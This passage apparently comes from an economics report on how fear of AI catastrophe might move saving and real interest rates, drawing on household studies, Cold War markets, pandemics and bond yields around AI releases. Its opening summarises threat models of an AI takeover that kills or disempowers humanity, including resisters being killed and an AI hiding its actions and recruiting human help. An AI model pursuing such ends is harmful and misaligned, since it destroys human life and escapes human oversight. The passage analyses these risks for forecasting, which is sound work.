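One argument for expecting extinction is that few levels of AI capability would be enough to kill half of humanity but not the rest. Levin, replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that people who saw an AI destroying their environment would fight back, which would give it a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, power grids and armies limit the damage until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

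Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If there is a takeover, the expected share of deaths is about 89%, which leaves a bondholder an 11% chance of survival. Therefore, even if bonds paid in full, fear of a takeover would lower the yield only if survivors lost more than about two thirds of their consumption with γ = 2, or 42% with γ = 4.

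Extinction could also be gradual. In a January essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), one of the researchers behind the idea of "gradual disempowerment" argues that people could lose control to AI step by step and still die out, and thinks this could be more likely than not.

One reason to expect survivors is that killing everybody is hard. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes his team's attempt to work out how AI might do it. The team concluded that exploding all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. The team couldn't rule out extinction, because a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone and a few hundred megatons of especially powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.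 But AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help and hide its actions, and keep going after society collapsed.

This is better evidence about whether the species would survive than about whether bondholders would. To investors, a catastrophe that left 800,000 people alive, or one person in 10,000, would be practically the same as extinction. With γ = 2, the survivors would have to lose 99% of their consumption before their greater need for money offset the effect of the deaths on a bond's price, and the bond would still have to be paid in full.

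Greenblatt expects survivors for a different reason. Keeping people alive would probably delay a powerful AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that they would both have one and act on it. One commenter on the notes puts the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%. The argument depends heavily on this probability, and there is little evidence about it. Even if Greenblatt is right, an AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might not care whether they own anything.

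Takeovers therefore seem more likely to raise yields than to lower them, whichever side is right about deaths. The partial-disaster reading is more convincing for accidents, deliberate misuse and lost incomes, which would leave most people alive and governments in place. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected major AI harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Much larger events of this kind would resemble the disasters on Barro's list.

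### What surveys of AI researchers measure

The best-known survey question about AI catastrophe combines extinction and disempowerment, so the answers don't show how probable researchers think each one is. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

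Suppose bond investors agree with the median answer of 5% and expect any catastrophe to happen within 30 years, although the question sets no date. If the 5% is all extinction, it raises the 30-year yield by 0.17 percentage points. If it is all disempowerment that cuts people's consumption by 30% while their bonds still pay, it lowers the yield by 0.17 points with γ = 2, or by half a point with γ = 4. If disempowerment makes the bonds worthless, the yield rises by 0.17 points.

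Individual experts' p(doom) figures have the same problem. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people who quote them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts don't say what period their figures cover. This matters because a bond's yield depends on the danger before the bond matures.

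Disempowerment may account for much of the combined probability. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used a rough comparison with past events to conclude that the expected degree of AI control over the world was far greater than the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel comes closer to separating the two outcomes, because its question covers only deaths. But the question includes any death toll above 10%, and the published highlights give no separate forecast for extinction or for disempowerment.

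An older forecasting tournament did ask about extinction separately. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2% and 0.4%. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it suggests that both groups thought at least three quarters of such catastrophes would leave survivors.

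If three quarters of AI catastrophes stop short of extinction, and those kill a fifth of people, fear of AI catastrophes lowers the yield when investors expect survivors to lose more than about 23% of their consumption with γ = 2, or 12% with γ = 4. If investors expect bonds to pay only half of what was promised, the thresholds rise to 45% and 26%. Forecasters in the tournament weren't asked how poor survivors would be or whether their bonds would be repaid, so the split between extinction and lesser catastrophes isn't enough to determine whether yields should rise or fall.

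## Household evidence: saving under fear of death and of nuclear war

The extinction argument starts from the claim that people save less when they think they are less likely to be alive in the future. Nobody can test this on extinction, so most of the evidence comes from people whose own chance of dying changed or who learned something new about it.

### AIDS treatment in Malawi

In the basic saving condition, a lower chance of survival always makes saving less attractive, but the condition leaves out some of the reasons people save. Baranov and Kohler (2017), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, point out that someone who expects a longer life may have more years of old age to pay for, but may also have more working years in which to earn the money. Someone who fears an early death may save for medical care and a funeral. Expecting a longer life could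 therefore raise or lower saving.

Baranov and Kohler studied whether savings in Malawi grew faster among people who lived nearer to antiretroviral therapy, the drug treatment that keeps people with HIV alive. They used interviews with the same 1,379 people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The Malawian government began to provide the therapy free in 2004, and it reached clinics near the surveyed villages an average of seven months before the 2008 interviews. The median road distance to the nearest clinic with the drugs fell from 27 km to 9 km, which matters because most people there walk, cycle or hitchhike.

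People who lived nearer to treatment saved more. In 2006, 22% of people had any savings. Living 5.8 km nearer to treatment raised that share by 7 percentage points in 2008 and by 10 points in 2010. It also raised the total amount saved in 2010 by about half. The 10-point estimate rises to 14 points after adjusting for population density and the distance to roads, markets, schools and ordinary clinics. Living near a clinic that didn't offer the treatment had no effect on savings.

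Better health among the sick can't explain this. Only 4% of the sample had HIV, and among people who had tested negative the effect in 2010 was 18 points. Leaving out households with a recent death, a serious illness or a child from another family made little difference to the result.

Changed beliefs are a more likely explanation. Interviewers asked people to put up to ten beans on a plate to show how likely they thought they were to die within five years. In 2006 the average answer was 39%, although the true risk for people in their late thirties was about 10%. After treatment arrived, people who lived near it became less pessimistic than people who lived far away. Baranov and Kohler calculate that living 5.8 km closer to treatment added about six years of expected life.

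They also estimate that the same 5.8 km raised the saving rate by 3–4 percentage points, and that each extra year of expected life raises it by 0.2 points. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since 3–4 points over six years would be 0.5–0.7 points a year. Both are much less certain than the finding that more people had savings.

The study has other weaknesses. The survey didn't ask about savings before 2006, so nobody can check directly whether saving near the clinics was already rising. Baranov and Kohler estimated earlier savings from income and possessions, and found no such trend. Their measure also covers only money, although much of a Malawian farmer's wealth is in land, housing and animals. An index of household possessions, including animals, fell slightly near the clinics, so some people may have changed the form of their wealth instead of adding to it. Treatment also made people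 less anxious, which might have affected their work and spending regardless of what they thought about the distant future.

### Telling people that others live longer

A randomised experiment avoids the problem that villages near clinics may differ from others. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment in Malawi with 1,481 people aged 45 and over. The researchers paired villages of similar size and chose one of each pair at random. People in the chosen villages watched three short films in which actors explained that Malawians now live longer, then saw a chart of how many out of ten people of their own age and sex would still be alive in five and ten years.

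This experiment did not find that higher life expectancy directly caused more saving, although Chow and colleagues cite it as evidence of that. A year later, people in the chosen villages put a healthy person's chance of surviving five years, at their own age, about 4 percentage points higher than people in the other villages did. Estimates of their own survival differed between the two groups by only 0.4 points (standard error 1.4), and that difference had also been small two weeks after the films. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024), the published version, reports the same result and suggests that people know more about their own health than about other people's, so general statistics don't sway them much.

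The experiment's estimated effect on money savings was positive but too imprecise to rule out zero. The trial's entry in a public register, Ciancio et al. (2022), *The Benefits of Knowledge*, lists savings among the behaviours the researchers planned to study. Spending on farm tools rose by about 24%, and households owned 1.4 more animals, compared with an average of 9.3 at the start. Most of the extra animals were chickens, which a family can eat or sell within months, so they are weak evidence of planning for the distant future.

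People invested more even though they didn't expect to live longer themselves. Ciancio and colleagues guess that these people expected other members of the household to live longer and benefit from the tools and animals, but have no direct evidence for this. If it is true, the experiment is quite relevant to extinction, which would kill the family as well as the saver.

Other attempts to change people's beliefs have had similarly limited results. Baranov and Kohler describe an earlier study by Rebecca Thornton, in which Malawians who learned whether they had HIV soon drifted back to their old beliefs and didn't measurably change their saving. In an online experiment by Hurwitz, Mitchell and Sade (2021), *Enhancing Longevity Awareness to Improve Retirement Security*, descriptions of life expectancy and of the risk of outliving one's money did make people more interested in saving and in insurance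 against a long life. But many people who express an interest in saving never act on it.

### Huntington's disease and pessimism in the United States

People with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, live to about 60 on average. A genetic test can show, long before symptoms appear, that someone will develop it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) compared people who learned at different ages that they carried the gene. According to Chow and colleagues' summary, those who found out early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

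This is a large effect, but it concerns schooling rather than saving. Schooling is more relevant to extinction in one respect, because a person who dies can leave her savings to her children but her degree is lost with her, as everything would be in an extinction. However, Huntington's disease usually begins to damage movement and thinking in middle age, so a student who carries the gene expects a shorter career as well as a shorter life, and might leave college because of the shorter career alone. People who choose to take the test early may also differ from those who wait.

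Studies of improvements in health find effects on schooling too. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney find that when deaths in childbirth fell sharply in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, girls' schooling rose by about 0.11 years for each extra year of life expectancy. In Malawi, where AIDS treatment adds more years to women's lives than to men's, Baranov and Kohler compare girls with boys and get a similar figure, 0.12. Their estimate is imprecise and assumes that parents had no other reason to start favouring girls' education.

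The main evidence on saving in a rich country that Chow and colleagues review is a survey analysed by Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle (2019). Americans who were more pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social and economic background. This fits the theory, but pessimism may not be the cause. Impatient people may both save little and neglect their health, which would justify their pessimism without making it the reason they save little.

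Together, these studies make it fairly likely that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. The evidence is stronger for schooling than for saving. For saving, it depends mostly on one good but short study of cash in rural Malawi.

### Fear of nuclear war

A nuclear war would threaten everyone at once, so it is a closer parallel to extinction than one person's illness. The economist Joel Slemrod began to study its effect on saving in 1982, and later worked with the political scientist Bruce Russett. They used three kinds of evidence:

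- The American private saving rate over the course of the Cold War, which they compared with opinion polls about the risk of war and with the Doomsday Clock. The clock is a symbolic dial that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when it judges the danger to be greater.
- Saving rates and fear of war in 19 rich countries in the 1980s.
- A survey of 431 Americans in 1990.

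In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues cite this work as support for their theory, but their account of the results is inconsistent. They report that greater fear went with more saving in the American survey and over time, but with less saving across countries. Only the cross-country result supports the theory.

*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1993) found, as its title indicates, that less fear of nuclear war went with more saving in survey data. In time-series data, a positive correlation between the saving rate and the Doomsday Clock's minutes to midnight would also mean that people saved more when they felt safer, because more minutes mean less danger.

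Even if all three results support the theory, they are weak evidence. The *Bulletin* had moved the clock only ten times by 1982, and the Cuban Missile Crisis ended too quickly for it to move the clock. Fear of war rose and fell slowly, over decades in which inflation, pensions and the age of the population also changed, and any of these could have affected saving. With only 19 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.46, positive or negative, to be unlikely to arise by chance. Countries whose people feared war more may also have differed in their taxes or welfare systems.

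The survey avoids some of these problems because all the respondents lived in the same country at the same time. But with 431 people, divided evenly into the more and the less fearful, the share who save would have to differ by nearly 10 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A generally gloomy person might also both expect war and see little point in saving, a problem that also affects the evidence on beliefs about survival.

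Fear of nuclear war is also hard to interpret because, as Chow and colleagues note, even an all-out war need not kill everyone. Survivors would be poor, which is a reason to save more, but their savings might be gone. Suppose someone thinks she has an even chance of surviving a war, and that if she did, her consumption and the value of her savings would both be halved. With γ = 2, the multiplier on a unit of savings is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, so fear of war gives her no reason to change how much she saves.

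If she is sure to survive but expects to keep only a tenth of her savings, the multiplier is 0.4 and she should save less. So even a reliable finding that fear of nuclear war reduces saving wouldn't show that people were responding to the risk of death, because they might have expected to lose their money instead.

### What this implies for extinction and interest rates

The risk of one's own death could affect saving either less or more than the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner's model implies that people who care about their descendants should cut their saving more for a risk of extinction than for an equal risk to themselves. But villagers in the Malawian survey went to about three funerals a month, and a danger people see that often probably changes their behaviour more than one they have only read about.

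Baranov and Kohler's estimates give a rough idea of how large an effect to look for. The table assumes a person who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years and who comes to believe in a constant yearly risk of extinction. The last two columns use the paper's own figure of 0.2 points of saving per year of expected life, and 0.6, the middle of the range that its other estimates imply.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Expected years of life lost | Fall in saving rate at 0.2 points a year | Fall in saving rate at 0.6 points a year |
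|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 5.4 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 50% | 13.9 | 2.8 points | 8.3 points |

Nobody knows whether figures from rural Malawi apply to people with pensions and mortgages. If they do, someone who accepts a 5% chance of extinction, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would barely change her saving. If saving rates vary between households with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a survey would need about 50,000 households, half worried and half not, to have a good chance of detecting a half-point gap between the two groups' saving rates. A survey the size of Russett and Slemrod's could detect only a very large response.

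Even a clear fall in some people's saving would not show that interest rates rise, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Villagers near a clinic and villagers far from it faced the same market, so comparing them measures how much people want to change their saving at a given rate of return, but not how far the return would have to rise if everyone wanted to save less at once. If only a few people are afraid, others can buy their bonds at a slightly lower price.

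If fear makes people across a whole country want to save less, a rise in interest rates will limit the fall in saving, because higher rates encourage people to save. If nuclear fear did reduce total American saving, rates can't have risen enough to prevent it. In a small country that borrows freely from abroad, fear could reduce saving a great deal without changing the rate. Saving could therefore be lower in the more frightened of Slemrod's 19 countries even if all of them had the same real interest rate.

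Fear of AI is harder to study this way than fear of illness because it can lead people to save either more or less. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, while those who expect it to kill everyone have a reason to save less, yet both might tell a pollster that they worry a great deal about AI. A survey comparing the savings of worried and unworried people could therefore find no difference even if everyone behaved as the theory predicts. To test the extinction argument, researchers would have to ask about each outcome separately, and about when people expect it.

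## Market evidence: interest rates in wars, pandemics and nuclear crises

Market interest rates offer a more direct test than household saving of whether fear of disaster lowers real rates. If it does, real rates should have been low in the most frightening years of the twentieth century and should have risen as the danger passed. Mehra and Prescott argued in their 1988 reply to Rietz that neither happened.

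### Real rates and the danger of war

Mehra and Prescott argued that many Americans expected the Depression to return just after the Second World War, and that real rates should have risen as that fear faded. They also argued that the chance of nuclear war must have been low before 1945, and was presumably higher before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 than after it, so real rates should have fallen and then recovered. They saw no sign of this in the data.

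The nuclear example is the weaker one, because a nuclear war would kill bondholders as well as impoverish them. These risks have opposite effects on real rates and can cancel, as in the earlier example of a saver with an even chance of surviving, so rates can stay steady even when investors are quite afraid. The Depression example is harder to answer, but the Federal Reserve held down yields on long Treasury bonds until 1951, while inflation swung from 14% in 1947 to slightly below zero in 1949. Real rates in those years therefore show little about what investors would have accepted in a free market.

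Barro looked at past wars. Expected real interest rates in the United States were low during major wars, including the Second World War, even though heavy government borrowing should have pushed them up. Barro's explanation is that a war makes further disaster more likely, which raises demand for safe assets enough to absorb the extra borrowing. Shares were also cheap relative to earnings in these wars, as the versions of the model with a high ψ predict.

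The Second World War is poor evidence that fear of disaster lowers real interest rates. From 1942 the Federal Reserve kept the yield on three-month Treasury bills at 0.375%. Consumer prices rose by about 6% in 1943, so people who held bills lost more than 5% of their purchasing power that year. But the government also controlled prices and rationed goods. Households saved partly because they had little to spend money on; nobody could buy a new car, for example. After most controls ended in 1946, prices rose by 18% within the year, which suggests that official inflation had understated the wartime shortages. Rationing and the fixed bill yield could have produced low real rates even if nobody had feared a disaster worse than the war itself.

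### Treasury yields in October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a better test because the danger rose suddenly and faded within weeks. On the evening of 22 October, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would block further weapons shipments. Six days later, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street*, reports that Treasury yields "barely moved" the day after the speech. The four-week bill yield fell by half a basis point.

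A danger that should pass within weeks would show most clearly in the yield on four-week bills. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction before a bill matures would lower its price by 0.1%. Because investors would earn that discount in only four weeks, the bill's annualized yield would rise by 1.3 percentage points. The same chance would add just one basis point to a ten-year yield, so steady long-bond yields are almost no evidence of whether investors feared extinction that month.

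The calm in the bill market is more informative, but the Federal Reserve was partly responsible. According to the New York Fed, policy in October and early November particularly emphasized keeping the money market steady because of the crisis. If frightened investors had started selling bills, the Fed would probably have supplied enough cash to stop yields from rising far.

*Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) plots the gaps between long and short Treasury yields around the Cuban missile crisis. The gaps were mostly stable, but some rose sharply for a day, especially the one between ten-year and six-month yields. Most narrowed after the crisis. Fear of extinction within weeks would have narrowed the gap by raising the six-month yield more than the ten-year yield, whereas fear of a war that people would survive could have widened it. The rises are therefore more consistent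 with fear of a partial disaster than with fear of extinction, though a few daily jumps are weak evidence.

The government even went ahead with a large refinancing. On 25 October, the New York Fed's *Treasury to Refund $11 Billion of Securities Maturing November 15* (1962) announced new securities to replace the maturing ones. The US Treasury's *Subscription figures for current exchange offering* (1962), published on 14 November, lists the replacements as certificates paying 3.125%, notes paying 3.5% and bonds paying 4%. Long Treasury bonds had yielded about 3.94% in September, according to the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Money Rates and Bond Prices* (1962), so the government seems to have borrowed at about the same rate as before the crisis.

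British government bonds did not benefit from a flight to safety either. Custos (1962) reported in the market column *Investment Notes* on 26 October that War Loan, a British government bond with no fixed repayment date, yielded 5.95%. Custos blamed the market's weakness partly on a recent boom in government bonds that was due for a correction.

### Shares and exposure to attack

Burdekin and Siklos report that American shares fell by 2.67% on 23 October and Canadian shares by 1.78%, while Mexican shares rose slightly. The American fall was much smaller than the 6.68% drop on 28 May that year, which had no obvious cause. The S&P 500 share index was about 8% higher on 23 November, at 61.54, than on 12 October, when it stood at 56.95 (Federal Reserve, 1962).

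Burdekin and Siklos argue that the crisis affected markets more than these averages suggest. They estimate that it lowered American share returns by almost 0.4 percentage points a day. They also find that on the worst 1% of days, greater uncertainty in the American market went with much lower returns in all three countries. The second estimate, however, uses several years of data, and most of the worst American days in 1962 came in May and June, before the crisis, so it shows more about how markets behave on very bad days than about how they responded to the crisis.

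Finer's comparison between companies is more convincing. The public and government planners expected the Soviet Union to attack large cities, so investors who took the danger seriously should have marked down companies based there. Finer compared the returns of 601 listed companies, adjusting for industry and each company's usual sensitivity to the market. Companies headquartered in the ten largest metropolitan areas returned 0.73 percentage points less than the rest on 23 October. Among larger companies, the gap was 0.99 points.

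Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Finer randomly reassigned the companies to big cities or elsewhere 1,000 times and never got a gap as large as the real one. The real gap was also the largest in either direction on any of 1,000 trading days around the speech. It narrowed sharply on 9 November, the first trading day after the government published photographs of missiles being removed. Companies based in Florida did worst, about 3.2 points below the comparison group, but there were only six.

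This is evidence that investors priced in a disaster that some people would survive. If they had expected everyone to die, it would not have mattered whether a company was based in New York or a small town. Differences between industries also support this interpretation. Shares in steel and aircraft companies rose, while those of toy makers fell by 8.8% and construction companies by 6.1%, as one would expect if investors foresaw a war economy.

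### How a flat bill yield could hide fear

Finer then asks whether such small market movements were consistent with what people told pollsters about nuclear war. Finer's model has three levels of tension between the superpowers, and war can start only at the highest, a crisis. Finer uses opinion polls and the record of crises between 1953 and 1965 to estimate that people gave a typical crisis a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war.

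Finer values bills in much the same way as the combined formula, with an even chance of survival, but allows a payment to keep some value for a dead owner, who may have heirs. The other values are those that best reproduce the market's movements. The last column multiplies them together to show how much a bill's promised payment is worth after a war, relative to normal times:

| Survivors' consumption after a war | Risk aversion (γ) | Share of the bill paid | Value of a payment if the owner dies | Multiplier |
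|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of normal | 2.00 | 65% | 100% | 2.6 |
| 25% of normal | 1.62 | 34% | 35% | 2.2 |
| 10% of normal | 1.41 | 14% | 8% | 1.9 |

All three multipliers are above 1, so fear of war makes bills more attractive and lowers their yield. But the model's yield hardly changes when a crisis begins, because investors also expect the crisis to end within a few months, most likely in peace, and share prices to recover. People who expect to be wealthier soon are less eager to hold bills, which raises the yield. With Finer's numbers, each effect moves the yield by between 20 and 35 percentage points at a yearly rate, and the two almost exactly offset each other.

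A flat bill yield is an unlikely result in this model, and Finer chose the parameters to produce it. The model therefore shows that a flat yield is compatible with a 9% chance of nuclear war, but not that investors thought the chance was that high. When relations first become tense in the model, share prices fall by about 4.6% and the bill yield falls by 9 to 13 basis points. When the crisis begins, share prices fall by 2.6%. Soviet arms shipments to Cuba had been in the news since the summer, so prices may already have reflected some of the fear by October.

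The values of γ are also low. Models that explain the equity premium with disasters usually need a γ of 3 or more, which would have implied larger movements. Finer concludes that either investors underreacted, they were less averse to risk than economists assume, or the polls did not capture the beliefs of the people who set prices. Fund managers had a further reason not to act, because they would gain little from having protected their clients' money if war came and would have to explain poor returns if it didn't. Burdekin and Siklos similarly point out that anyone who bet on a collapse would probably have died if the bet had succeeded.

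### Pandemics and wars since the fourteenth century

Unlike the Cuban crisis, in which markets responded to a threat, pandemics show what happens to interest rates after many people have died. Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor (2020) studied European real interest rates since the fourteenth century, including the years after twelve pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people. After removing short-term fluctuations, they compared the path of rates after each pandemic with the path expected without it.

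Real rates fell for about two decades after a pandemic, until they were 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, depending on the version of the study. They then took about two more decades to recover. After wars with similar death tolls, real rates rose.

The likely explanation is that a pandemic kills workers but leaves farms, mills and ships intact. With fewer people to work it, each unit of capital produces less, so its return falls. Suppose capital earns a third of all income, depreciates by 5% a year and yields 4% after depreciation. If a third of workers die, capital per worker rises by half and the yield drops to about 1.9%. If a tenth die, it drops to 3.4%. Wars also destroy capital, which makes the remainder scarcer and more productive. If a war destroyed a fifth of the capital stock and killed nobody, the yield would rise to 5.4%.

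This effect comes from a catastrophe that has already happened, and it would occur even if nobody had foreseen that catastrophe or expected another. Both theoretical channels depend on fear of a future catastrophe, so neither is at work here. The disaster models also assume that survivors are poor, which this effect does not require. Jordà and colleagues find, from sparser data, that wages rose somewhat after pandemics, as one would expect if workers had become scarce.

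Precautionary saving may also have contributed, since people who had lived through a plague had good reason to fear another. Jordà and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate with only a dozen pandemics, many of them close to wars or famines. A modern pandemic might have a smaller effect. COVID-19 killed mostly older people, many of whom had already retired, so it did little to change capital per worker.

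### How one crisis can change beliefs for decades

A disaster could also keep safe rates low long after output has recovered, because people who have seen one think another is more likely. Julian Kozlowski, Laura Veldkamp and Venky Venkateswaran (2018) use this idea to explain why safe rates stayed low for years after the 2008 financial crisis.

In their model, people don't know how likely extreme events are and estimate it from the data they have. Before 2008, the postwar American data contained nothing like the financial crisis, so people thought such a crisis had almost no chance of happening. The crisis then became a permanent part of the data, and each quiet year reduced its weight only slightly. People therefore kept paying more for assets that would be safe and easy to sell in another crisis.

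A crude version of this rule shows how slowly such a fear fades. Suppose people estimate the yearly hazard by dividing the number of known disasters by the number of years on record. After a century without a disaster, the estimate is zero. A disaster the next year raises it to 1%, and 30 more years without one lower it only to about 0.8%. With a loss of 29% and γ = 4, the safe rate falls by 2.9 percentage points at first and is still 2.2 points lower three decades later than before the disaster.

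Beliefs that depend on a long record need not follow the news from year to year, which partly answers Mehra and Prescott. That dependence also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any long period of low rates follows some crisis. People can't learn about extinction from the record, because nobody would survive to add it. They can learn only from near misses, and investors may read a near miss like the Cuban missile crisis as a sign either that the danger is high or that leaders can manage it.

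### March 2020

TIPS did not exist during the earlier episodes, but they did when COVID-19 reached the United States. By the start of March 2020, the ten-year TIPS yield had fallen to about −0.5% as investors moved into government bonds. It then rose to about 0.6% by 19 March, while share prices were collapsing.

Investment funds, foreign governments and heavily indebted traders all needed dollars at once, so they sold whatever they could, including Treasury bonds. Dealers could not absorb so many bonds, and TIPS fell more because they are harder to sell. The theory predicts that shares and safe bonds will also fall together when investors come to fear extinction, but that explanation would be absurd here. The ten-year yield rose by about one percentage point in two weeks, which would mean that the perceived chance of extinction within a decade had risen by roughly ten percentage points.

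The Federal Reserve then bought enormous amounts of Treasury bonds, and the ten-year TIPS yield was below zero again by the end of the month and close to −1% by August. Bond purchases don't change how deadly a virus is, so the quick reversal shows that the March spike came from the shortage of cash. The lower yields that followed look more like the partial-disaster effect, but the Fed's purchases and short-term rate cuts also pushed them down.

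If real yields rise suddenly during a frightening event but fall back once the central bank supplies cash, the rise probably reflected a rush to sell rather than fear of death. In October 1962, the Federal Reserve was steadying the market from the start, which may be why no similar spike appeared.

### Default and expected inflation

Government bonds were less safe further back in time. The historian Paul Schmelzing's long series of real interest rates, which Jordà and colleagues relied on, shows high rates during the Napoleonic Wars. British government bonds that paid £3 a year traded above £90 in 1792 but at times sold for less than £50 in 1797 and 1798, a yield of more than 6%.

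This looks like the opposite of Barro's account of American wars, perhaps because holders of these bonds had reason to doubt that they would be repaid. In 1797, the French government repudiated two thirds of its debt, and the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold. If investors expected a lost war to cut their consumption by 30% and their bond payments by two thirds, the multiplier would be 0.68 with γ = 2. Each percentage point of hazard would then raise the yield by about 0.3 points, even if everybody survived. Heavy wartime borrowing would have raised the yield further.

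Default risk also affects comparisons across centuries. Real rates have drifted down since the late Middle Ages, perhaps partly because governments became more reliable borrowers. A study that covers seven centuries therefore has to separate the effect of a plague or a war from the effect of a slow decline in default risk.

Even when default is unlikely, expected inflation can hide a change in the real rate. The yields from October 1962 are all nominal. If investors had seen a 1% chance of a war within the year that would double prices, expected inflation would have risen by one percentage point, and a one-point fall in the real rate would have left the nominal yield unchanged. Nobody surveyed investors' inflation expectations in those two weeks, so this remains possible, though it would require another coincidence, with the two changes offsetting each other.

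No past episode clearly shows how expected human extinction affects real interest rates. A clear test would require investors who expected no survivors, a danger that lasted long enough for them to trade on it, and a bond with no default risk whose real yield was free to move. Even during the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people, many lenders survived to collect their debts. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the worst of the danger lasted less than two weeks, the Federal Reserve was steadying the market, and most Americans thought their country could recover from a nuclear war.

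## Market evidence: bond yields since ChatGPT

New AI models come out often, so economists can average bond markets' responses to news about a single technology over many releases instead of relying on one crisis. In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi find that US government bond yields fell by about ten basis points around major releases. The fall was clearest around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. If faster AI progress mainly made investors fear extinction, yields should have risen.

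### Thirty release dates

The sample runs from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It covers major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Two models came out on 14 March 2023, so the 31 releases fall on 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi follow yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They also report results for 15 trading days each way. The windows start before the release because news about a model can leak. For instance, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

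Yields fell on both ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS. Treasury yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain the early decline, but so could causes unrelated to AI.

The windows overlap heavily. There are thirty windows of 61 days within roughly 800 trading days, so an average day falls in more than two of them, and every trading day in 2025 falls in at least one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yields as a sum of effects. A day three days after one release and ten days before another gets a "three days after" effect and a "ten days before" effect. They estimate all 61 daily effects together and add them up to get the total change. They assume that every release has the same effects and that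 overlapping effects simply add up, which they accept is imperfect.

### Could the fall be chance?

Yields also respond to inflation, jobs figures and the Federal Reserve, so they could fall around any 30 dates by chance. To see how large a fall could arise this way, Andrews and Farboodi picked random trading days, with the same number in each year as the actual releases, and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. Fewer than one in a hundred random sets gave a change in the ten-year Treasury yield as extreme as the actual one with the 15-day window, and about four in a hundred did with the 30-day window.

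This placebo test assumes that release dates are random within each year. They may not be, because a company might rush out a model when a rival releases one. A time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, which preserves any clusters of releases. However, it assumes that yield changes behave alike throughout the period. It also requires 199 days of later data, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025.

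A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. The study tested many maturities, so some low p-values could be due to chance. The table gives the study's p-values corrected for this.

| Release dates | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
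| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that shortened AI timelines | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that lengthened them | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is only moderately strong across all 30 dates but stronger for the 17 releases that shortened timelines, at least over the shorter window.

A single unrelated event could have produced the result, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 came out. Leaving out any one date makes little difference, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three makes the fall in yields statistically insignificant. The fall at long maturities persists after adjustment for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also remains significant when the random comparison dates come only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic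 reports or Treasury auctions.

### Releases that changed forecasts

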